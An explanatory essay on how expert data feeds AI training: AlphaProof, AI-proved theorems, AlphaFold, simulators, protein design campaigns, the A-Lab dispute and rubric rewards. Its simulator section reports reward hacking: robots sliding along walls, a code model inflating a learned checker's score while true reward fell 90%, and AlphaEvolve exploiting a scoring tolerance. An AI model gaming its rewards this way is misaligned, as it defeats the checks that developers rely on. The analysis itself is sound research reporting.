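AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, treats theorem proving as a single-player game. A position consists of the known facts and the goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic. DeepMind trained the system in several stages.

During pretraining, a network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text. DeepMind removed all Lean code from this data.

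The network was then fine-tuned on human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. It learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps and to estimate how many steps remained in a proof. Hales gives Mathlib's current size as nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, from over 700 contributors.

A theorem prover needs many different problems to train on, whereas every game of Go can start from the same empty board. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean, and DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to do the same. To improve the translator, DeepMind gave it problems that experts had already translated. If AlphaProof could prove the model's version equivalent to the expert's, that translation became a new training example. The translator eventually turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements.

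Many translations were wrong. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was correct 60% of the time. But a wrong translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check either result, so the reward is still correct. Wrong translations therefore do little harm in training, though they would invalidate a claim to have solved a particular problem.

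During reinforcement learning, AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others, using a tree search similar to AlphaGo Zero's. Each tactic lowered the score by one point, which favoured short proofs. When a tactic split a goal into parts that all needed proofs, only the longest proof counted towards the score, which encouraged AlphaProof to divide problems evenly. For example, splitting a goal into two parts that take five tactics each scores −5, while splitting it into parts that take two and eight scores −8, although both need ten tactics in total.

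The search converts an estimate of $n$ remaining steps into a value of

$$Q = \gamma^{\,n-1}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant below 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, a goal one step from completion would have a value of 1, and a goal ten steps away would have a value of about 0.39. AlphaProof learned from the proofs and disproofs it found and discarded its failed attempts. It focused on statements it could solve only sometimes.

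**Training on variants.** For a very hard problem, Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of related ones, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trained on these and the original problem. The researchers guided Gemini with 791 examples, each pairing a problem with a useful variant.

These stages used all four kinds of expert input. A dash means that a stage needed no new input of that kind:

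| Stage | Traces | Tasks | Judgments | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Public code and mathematics | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | Mathlib proofs | – | – | – |
| Translating problems | 2,500 expert translations | 1 million problems in ordinary language | Comparisons of translations by about three Lean experts | Lean proofs that two statements are equivalent |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathlib proofs, as 10% of each training batch | About 3,500 problems that people had translated | – | Lean and Mathlib's definitions |
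| Training on variants | – | The target problem and 791 example pairs | – | Lean and Mathlib's definitions |

No expert had to grade proofs during AlphaProof's reinforcement learning. But Mathlib contributed to both the traces and the checks, because a Lean statement needs definitions of the things it mentions. Mathlib had too few definitions for Olympiad geometry, so the researchers often couldn't state those problems for AlphaProof. They also kept training it on human proofs throughout the main run. It is hard to tell how much AlphaProof needed those proofs without a run that left them out.

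Translating the problems took about 100,000 chip-days, more than the main reinforcement learning, which took about 80,000. Imitating Mathlib took about 10. On 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one chip and 43.7% with 12 hours. Training on variants, at an average of 500 chip-days per problem, raised the share solved to 58.3%.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days, far longer than contestants get. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, but on the first day they couldn't translate one of the two problems that AlphaProof failed to solve, because it was so awkward to state. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated 500 guesses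 for each. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong guesses for the first problem but only 7% for the sixth. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Two years later, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In May 2026, DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote all the proofs in Lean (Aaronson, *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*). That summer, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten problems on which no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. OpenAI said each cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) points out that it didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

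In September, Anthropic formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 11 days, its model wrote 13 million lines of Lean, about five times the size of Mathlib. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. But Anthropic's model was translating an argument that people had already found. Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies the source as a 1995 account by three mathematicians, so experts' written work guided the whole project.

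OpenAI's system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been an open problem. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard method's is NP-hard, and so probably impractical for any computer. OpenAI released the proof in October with a Lean certificate. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost nobody understood any of the proofs in the release.

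Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. In messages on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), she said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She also said the proof introduces a completely new code, built by a strange recursive construction, although she suspected a more natural proof might exist. Her reaction is good evidence that the system found something that wasn't in the human literature. It also shows a limit of Lean as a verifier, since Lean accepts any valid proof, however obscure.

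The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the zeros in a certain strip lie on one line. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) says that AI had already proved that they were within 3/8 of that line. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, released a full proof in 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no traditional paper in English. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written.

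Mathematicians checked Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about a day, even though it ran to millions of lines. Lean and number theory experts had already carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to read the whole proof to find out what he had proved. Two programs confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists further checks, including that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker processed the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

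Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers. Any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes it must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Anthropic proved a stronger lower bound on circuit size than OpenAI did. In the same month, OpenAI produced Lean-checked results on the Fourier transform, and Anthropic produced Lean-checked results on lattice cryptography.

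None of these proofs establishes how much expert data the models needed. Lean verifies that a proof is correct regardless of whether the model trained on rewards from Lean, solutions by experts or both. AlphaProof's results are much weaker, but they are better evidence on this question because DeepMind described what people supplied at each stage.

Some AI results can be checked without a proof assistant. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map. In 2026 AI helped find a counterexample that people can quickly check by hand, by calculating one determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how many independent solutions its equation has. That year's record ranks depended more visibly on experts, because the AI-assisted searches extended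 a technique that people had invented.

### What mathematicians still do

Most of the famous results answered questions that people had asked. Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946, and Quanta Magazine (2026) calls its solution the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. The American Institute of Mathematics hosts a workshop list of research problems stated in Lean, including the Riemann hypothesis as Problem 17, with the keyword `sorry` in place of each proof. Such a list provides tasks and a way to check solutions, but no traces.

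Experts also judge which answers matter. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that he had never heard of the Jacobian conjecture before its disproof. A later set of OpenAI results affected him much more, partly because it included a problem he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school. Lean can't measure that kind of importance, and mathematicians from different fields may disagree about it. Hubert and colleagues describe giving AI a sense of mathematical taste as an open research question. They also distinguish solving problems with existing concepts from building theories that need new ones.

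New concepts need definitions, and a poor definition can affect every theorem that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help with formalization but warn that rushing to formalize everything could do lasting damage. Experts carefully check Mathlib's code, but they can't do the same for libraries that grow by millions of lines in a week or two. Someone still has to check the definitions in those libraries, even though the proof assistant's kernel can check the proofs.

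Explaining proofs may also take more of mathematicians' time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts managed to unpack an earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, but not other recent AI proofs. AI can help with this work too. Moshkovitz used Astra to piece together claims scattered across the Unique Games paper. Some mathematicians now also use AI to check human proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, has AI translate his own papers into Lean and gives instructions for others to do the same.

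AI may not need to learn from mathematicians' judgments to keep finding proofs, because Lean can provide the rewards and a system could choose its own questions. But for those questions to lead to mathematics that people find valuable, the system needs some information about what they value.

### Proofs about software

Proof assistants can also formally verify software. Earlier verified programs, such as the CompCert compiler, took experts a great deal of work. Con-leche, a recent example, has the unusually clear specification that it must never accept a false proof. In October 2026, Anthropic extended this kind of verification to 123 open-source libraries.

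For most software, much of the human judgment goes into the specification. A company could prove that a program for reading dates never crashes, and the program could still read 3 April as 4 March. If the company also required the dates to be correct, someone would have to decide what "03/04" means. A stronger model can help find gaps like this, but the right choice of meaning depends on what users need.

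The proof assistant Lean could guarantee that a tax calculator followed a formal version of the tax code for every possible return. But a tax lawyer would first have to turn the law into exact rules and decide what to do where the wording was ambiguous. If the lawyer misread an exemption, the proof would still be valid, but the calculator would apply the mistake to every return involving that exemption.

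## Experiments and simulators as judges of scientific AI

A proof assistant can check a theorem about prime numbers, but finding out whether a new protein binds to a tumor cell requires making the protein and measuring the binding. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so science looks like a good field for learning from outcomes. But every measurement costs money and takes time, and someone has to interpret the instrument's reading.

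An AI system can be graded against measurements that laboratories have already made, by a simulator, or by a new experiment. Costs vary hugely between fields, but rough figures look like this:

| Source of the grade | What one check involves | Cost per check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored measurement | Comparing a prediction with a database entry | Almost nothing to reuse, though measuring a protein structure costs about $100,000 in the first place | Under a second |
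| Simulator | Running a program | From a fraction of a cent to thousands of dollars | Milliseconds to days |
| New experiment | Making something and measuring it | Around $100 for a simple protein-binding test | Weeks, or years for a drug trial |

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* attributes AI's much faster progress in the digital world than in the physical one to speed of iteration. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts during training. The same number of binding tests would cost $530 million at $100 each, and a laboratory that measured 60 proteins a day would need about 240 years to run them. Reinforcement learning on that scale therefore has to get most of its grades from stored data or a simulator.

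### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters often find the shape by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. It held about 170,000 by 2020, when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. The archive's managers estimate that redoing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so redoing all the structures that served as AlphaFold's training labels would cost roughly $17 billion. DeepMind's training run took a few weeks on 128 processor cores.

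AlphaFold reads a protein's amino-acid sequence along with related sequences from other species. The related sequences help because two positions that tend to mutate together are often in contact in the folded protein. The network predicts each atom's position, and training penalizes it for being far from the measured one. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest whose organizers collect structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organizers treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

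AlphaFold had no expert reasoning traces to imitate, because nobody could reliably reason from a protein's sequence to its shape. That is probably part of why it could become so much better than people at the task. But every label required expert work, and a difficult protein could take a doctoral student years. The labels also depend on judgment, because X-rays give a blurred map of where the electrons are, and a crystallographer decides how the chain runs through it. Crystallographers normally set aside 5% to 10% of the X-ray data and check whether the finished model predicts it, which catches many bad fits.

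AlphaFold learned partly from its own output. DeepMind had an earlier copy predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins, then trained the final network on the high-confidence parts of those predictions as well as on real structures. This improved its accuracy, but the earlier copy had been trained on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank.

AlphaFold is good evidence that a system can surpass experts without copying their reasoning, but it still depended on their experimental work. The rules of Go determine the winner of every finished game, whereas somebody had to fund an experiment to determine each protein structure. The archive of those structures has gaps where the work was hardest, such as proteins that won't form crystals. Developers also can't use it to grade a protein that a model has just invented, because nobody has measured that protein. They need a simulator or an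 experiment for that, and the simulator they use most is a structure predictor like AlphaFold.

### How a model exploits a simulator

Every simulator is wrong about something, and each error is an opportunity for reward hacking.

In a 2019 robot-navigation contest, the simulator, Habitat, let virtual robots slide along a wall when they hit it at an angle. The trained programs learned to use this to slide around obstacles, taking shortcuts that a real robot couldn't. Kadian, Truong and colleagues then ran the same set of navigation programs in the simulator and on a physical robot. Across programs, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, so the contest's rankings were a poor guide to which program would work best on a real robot. Adjusting the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844.

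Another common measure is the size of the gap for a single policy $\pi$:

$$\Delta(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

where $J$ is the average score. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality has a gap of 30 points. If every policy had the same gap, the simulator would still pick the best one. The correlation is therefore more informative for training, which works by comparing alternatives.

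The gap tends to grow as a system searches harder. Reddy and Karmakar prove this for a simple case, in which simulated scores and true quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $\rho$. If the simulator picks the best of $N$ candidates, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true quality of the winner}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[\text{simulated score of the winner}]$$

with both measured in standard deviations above the average. The best of 1,000 candidates has a simulated score of about 3.2. If $\rho$ is 0.5, its true quality averages only 1.6, and finding a candidate whose true quality was 3.2 would mean searching through about 12 billion. The formula is optimistic in one respect, since it predicts that more search always helps a little. A simulator with an exploitable error can make the true result worse.

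When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model to write programs with a fixed learned checker as the reward, the checker's scores rose while the true reward, measured by running the programs, fell by 90%. When they kept retraining the checker on real results for about 10% of the programs, the true reward ended up six times as high as with the fixed checker. In their smaller experiments, labels on the system's current outputs were about ten times as useful as labels on random ones. A laboratory could likewise simulate most designs and measure a few of the ones the model is currently proposing. Robotics engineers also randomly vary friction, weight and other simulator settings during training, so that a policy can't depend on one particular error.

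### AlphaEvolve and the dispute over chip layout

Sutton's objection that any simulation is tiny compared with the world has little force when the evaluator computes exactly what people care about. Google's AlphaEvolve does best in such cases. Its user writes a scoring program, Gemini models suggest changes to some code, and the versions that score well become starting points for further changes. One result, which anyone can confirm with algebra, was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs.

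AlphaEvolve also did well with a real simulator. Google has to fit computing jobs onto machines, and a poor fit can leave a machine with spare memory but no free processors. AlphaEvolve wrote a short scheduling rule and tested it in a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centers. Google then deployed the rule and found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Outsiders can't check that figure, but it comes from running the rule on real machines. Google's past workloads presumably resemble its future ones, and the rule was short enough for engineers to read.

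Even a scoring program for a mathematics problem can accept wrong answers. The mathematician Terence Tao described asking AlphaEvolve for polygons in which every corner is the same distance from four others. The scoring program allowed a tiny difference between the distances, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the corners in almost the same place. Tao and his collaborators immediately recognized this as cheating and could fix the scoring program.

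Chip layout is a much more contested case. A block of a chip contains large memory units, called macros, and a great many smaller cells. Engineers try to place the macros so that the wires are short and uncrowded. Evaluating a layout fully with commercial design software can take hours or days, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Google's researchers trained their system on a quick estimate instead:

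$$R = -W - \lambda C - \gamma D$$

Here $W$ is the estimated wire length, $C$ is congestion, $D$ is component density, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are the weights on congestion and density. In *Nature* in 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that the system could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers on all the main measures.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce this in 2023. In most of their tests, simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, did better. They also found that the quick estimate correlated poorly with a layout's quality after the full design process. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training on earlier chip blocks, used about a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, and stopped training too soon. *Nature* investigated,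 did not retract the paper, and published an addendum in 2024. Google says it has used the system on several generations of its AI chips.

Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they work. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats older search methods given the same time and computing power, which is mostly what the critics dispute. Settling that would require comparing the methods on the same modern chip and scoring the layouts with the full design software. Because Google's chip designs are secret, the two sides argue instead about results on public substitutes, and about a quick estimate of layout quality.

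### GPT-6's proteins

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, tests whether a general-purpose model can design proteins. It reports that the models designed structures and sequences using reasoning and code. In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, very small proteins meant to bind to a chosen spot on a target. The company Onava made the proteins and tested them against five human targets.

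Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, gives the breakdown:

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

All five targets had at least one success, but more than half of the successes came from IL-17A, and a single hit on TrkA is weak evidence.

Specialized models did much of the design work in this experiment. GPT-6.2 proposed the three-dimensional shapes, SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 picked which designs were worth making. These tools learned largely from the Protein Data Bank, so the expert labels behind AlphaFold contributed here too. The 10.9% result is for the whole combination, so it doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 added. Running shapes from another source through the same tools would be a better test of that.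 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) points out that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported 19%, though the comparison is loose because the targets and filters differed.

The experiment also shows the gap between simulator and reality. All 322 designs had passed the computer filters, but 287 showed no binding. OpenAI had already warned in describing an earlier protein model that computer-only evaluations of such models are "often of limited value".

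GPT-6 did better when it started from a molecule that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound their target. It also rewrote pieces of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of the 272 new versions still bound. But OpenAI's best internal model was much worse than ESMFold2 at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A developer with only the general model would therefore have a much worse filter for new designs.

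### When the model runs the campaign

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory earlier in 2026 to make a protein more cheaply in a cell-free mixture, which contains a cell's protein-making machinery without the living cell. GPT-5 proposed batches of recipes, a program rejected any that the robots couldn't carry out, and the measurements went back to the model. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 recipes, and the cost fell to 40% below the previous best.

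The test protein glows, so an instrument can measure the yield of hundreds of mixtures at once without a person looking at any of them. Choosing it made feedback much easier to collect, but it also limits the result, because the best recipe for a glowing test protein may not be the best one for a drug.

A larger test of design skill came in August. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview design binders for 16 targets in campaigns of 24 to 48 hours. The models researched each target, decided where the binder should attach, installed and ran open-source design tools, and submitted 30 ranked designs. Nobody changed their design decisions, and two outside laboratories made every design exactly as submitted and measured it.

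Measurements were usable for 15 targets, and the models found binders for 14 of them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound. Of the designs that a model had ranked first, 49% bound, so the rankings helped predict which designs would bind. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* gives 10% to 15% as the typical rate for the field. On a target called TREM2, 80% of Claude's designs bound, compared with 38.3% in an earlier competition run by Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories.

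Claude used many of the same specialized models that human designers use, and it had a long prompt from experts explaining which tools to use, which scores to trust and what tends to go wrong. Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, puts the prompt at 16,000 words and compares it to a PhD thesis on protein design. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, thinks perhaps a couple of thousand people could have written it, and says almost none of its content was secret, though much of it had circulated only in laboratory conversations and messages.

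This prompt is a form of expert data that is easy to overlook in debates about training. The experts wrote down their knowledge once, rather than demonstrating or grading campaigns, and the models received it at the start of every run. Running the same campaigns without the prompt would show how much it helped.

Wilke has other doubts. The targets were well known, so Claude may have found published settings that had already worked for them, or favored designs that resembled known binders. New tools may also have come out since the competitions. These explanations would make Claude's results less surprising, but reading the literature and picking the best available tool is a large part of what a protein designer does. Wilke's more serious complaint is that the models produced each set of designs in one go. They didn't vary a setting and measure the effect, so they learned nothing about protein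 design that other people could use.

A developer might want to stop there to save money and time. Horsman reports that one run covering many targets used 12,500 hours on high-end graphics processors, which would cost $37,500 at Wilke's price of about $3 an hour. He guesses that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000. In *Anthropic designed. Twist delivered*, Twist Bioscience advertises results for 1,260 designs in under 21 days. That is very fast for biology, but ten rounds at that speed would still take most of a year.

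### The A-Lab dispute

When experiments judge a model, its reward comes from an instrument and from the person or software that interprets the readings. Reddy and Karmakar describe reality as a reward that "cannot be gamed, only predicted", which is fair as a description of nature but leaves out these two steps. A robot laboratory in California showed how much can go wrong in them.

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. According to Berkeley Lab, it has three robotic arms, eight furnaces and about 200 starting powders. Software chooses a target compound that calculations predict to be stable and proposes a recipe. The robots mix and heat the ingredients, then take an X-ray diffraction pattern of the product, and a machine-learning program infers from the pattern which compounds are present. If the product contains too little of the target, the software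 tries another recipe.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described A-Lab's first long run. According to Chemistry World, the paper claims that A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71%.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. One of their main objections concerns disorder. A calculation may predict a crystal in which two metals occupy alternating positions, but in a hot furnace the metals may scatter randomly over those positions instead. The result has the same chemical formula and a very similar X-ray pattern, but it is a different material, and often one that chemists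 already know. The ordered version should produce some extra peaks, but these can be weak, so a program that checks the data only against the ordered crystal can easily report a success mistakenly.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, defended the work but conceded, as VentureBeat reported, that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples". (XRD is X-ray diffraction, and refinement means fitting a crystal model to the pattern.) Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later published a fuller reply in *Author Correction*. They re-analyzed the patterns by hand and found that A-Lab had reached the right conclusion for 36 of 40 compounds, while the other four were inconclusive. They removed another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also said that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the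 paper's title no longer includes the word.

The correction largely settles the argument about novelty in the critics' favor. The researchers' position held up better on whether A-Lab made its target compounds. Leaving the mistaken compound out of both the successes and the attempts gives a success rate of 36 out of 57, or 63%. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis, but the original team did it, using its own data.

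If A-Lab had been training a language model on these results, each misread pattern would have led to a reward for a recipe that made the wrong material. More experiments wouldn't have fixed this, because the program would have misread the next disordered crystal in the same way. People who knew about disorder needed to look at the patterns.

### What a measurement takes over from experts

A good measurement makes expert opinion about whether a design will work much less important. An experienced designer might pick the five most promising of 30 candidate proteins, but if a laboratory can test all 30 for around $100 each, that opinion is worth at most a few thousand dollars. Expert judgment also matters much less for deciding afterwards who was right.

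People still have to decide what an experiment should measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both tested binding, which is quick to measure, but a protein can bind its target without having any useful effect on a cell. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no figures for binding strength, potency or toxicity. A model trained only to design proteins that bind might get steadily better at that while its proteins remained useless as drugs. Somebody who understands the disease has to choose a test that comes closer to what a patient needs, and such tests are usually slower.

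Instruments also need calibration. Binding tests normally include a protein known to bind, to show that the instrument can detect binding, and an unrelated protein, to catch designs that stick to everything. Twist also checked the purity of each of Claude's designs before reporting how strongly it bound. Experts can set up controls like these once for a whole batch, so the work per design falls as the number of designs grows.

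Artifacts are harder to spot in advance, because someone has to notice each kind of problem before anyone can write a check for it. In Anthropic's study, the target without usable measurements was a form of a protein called GDF-8, which Adaptyv Bio excluded because its molecules were probably clumping together. An automatic pipeline could have recorded those readings as successes or failures of Claude's designs, and a model trained on them would have learned about clumping.

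Horsman expects that choosing which experiments to run will become the scarce skill, now that a model can produce thousands of plausible candidates. AI may also take over more of the work of interpreting results. In the same post as the protein results, Anthropic described giving Claude Opus 5 the kinds of data that chemists use to judge whether a sample is pure and matches its label. A laboratory could test how far to trust such a model by slipping in deliberately contaminated or mislabeled samples. A chemist would have to prepare those samples and would need a good idea of which mistakes the model was likely to make.

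## Rewards built from expert rubrics and model judges

No proof assistant or laboratory instrument can test medical or legal advice. Developers can build a partial substitute from a rubric and a model judge, a language model that checks each training attempt against the rubric.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model this way on about 20,000 medical questions. One question describes a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is far too acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for dissolved salts). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient.

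A strong language model read each question with its reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria. It labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The Qwen model then wrote 16 answers to the question, and a judge marked every criterion as met or not. The reward for answer $y$ to question $x$ was

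$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then compared the 16 rewards as usual. With a single criterion, such as matching an answer key, the formula reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward.

Here are four criteria adapted from the bicarbonate question, applied to two invented answers. Answer A works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the formula.

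| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only part of the total | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says that the test results show severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 1.3/3.0 = 0.43 | 1.7/3.0 = 0.57 |

B scores higher, as it should, but A still gets 0.43 despite recommending more than five times the right dose. If most of the other answers scored lower, GRPO would make answers like A more likely. Choosing the weights is therefore a medical decision about which mistakes matter most.

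In a second version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, although it makes a low score harder to explain. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best model scored up to 31% higher than one trained on a judge's scores without a rubric. It also scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is in some ways more convincing, because that test has definite answers. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "contains correct information", worked less well than criteria specific to each question.

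Rubrics can also supplement a verifier. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalize bad reasoning even when it reaches the right number.

### Making a hundred expert verdicts go further

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) wanted to get as much training as possible from very little expert time. They work at the investment company Vanguard, where an AI assistant may need to turn a question into a good search query before it can find the right document.

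For about 100 rewritten questions, experts graded how well the search results answered the original question and explained their grades. The researchers condensed these explanations into four criteria: keeping the meaning (35% of the score), naming the important people and things (25%), being specific (25%) and being well formed (15%). Before training, they checked that a model judge using this rubric agreed with the experts. The final reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

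| Reward used in training | Answer among the top three passages | Groups of attempts with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | 71.9% | – |
| Pass or fail | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded search score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded search score plus rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The last column shows how often a group of samples gave GRPO a training signal. The graded search score made such groups about six times as common, though more than half of all groups still gave no signal. Rewriting the question gave better results than the original question only when the reward included the rubric. Results with the rubric were about 6 points higher than with pass-or-fail training, but only 2 points higher than with no rewriting. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher.

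The training run used about 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, so 100 expert verdicts helped grade about 630,000 rewrites. But Bansal and colleagues tested the method on a public set of general-knowledge questions with known answers, so they haven't yet shown that 100 verdicts are enough for financial advice.

### Expert-written against model-written rubrics

If a model can write the rubric as well as an expert can, developers may not need experts even for this. Gunjal and colleagues tested the idea by training the same model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions with different kinds of feedback. They then scored it on 1,000 other questions, using the physicians' rubrics:

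| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians were no better than the model's when the model had a reference answer to work from. Those reference answers come from experts, so this method still depends on experts' work. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o wrote rubrics without reference answers, and the trained model still scored 34.2%. On this evidence, having physicians write the rubrics added little.

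Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a much larger difference. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators then wrote a rubric for each task from the instructions alone. Several models had to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the human one:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
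|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% even when it used more computation to sample up to 32 rubrics of its own, but it reached 75.4% with just two human criteria.

In one example, a user asks what 120,000 in savings will come to after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%.

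Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. The choice of difficult pairs may also explain why the two studies disagree, since a rubric that fails on them can still give useful rewards on average. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may write better criteria.

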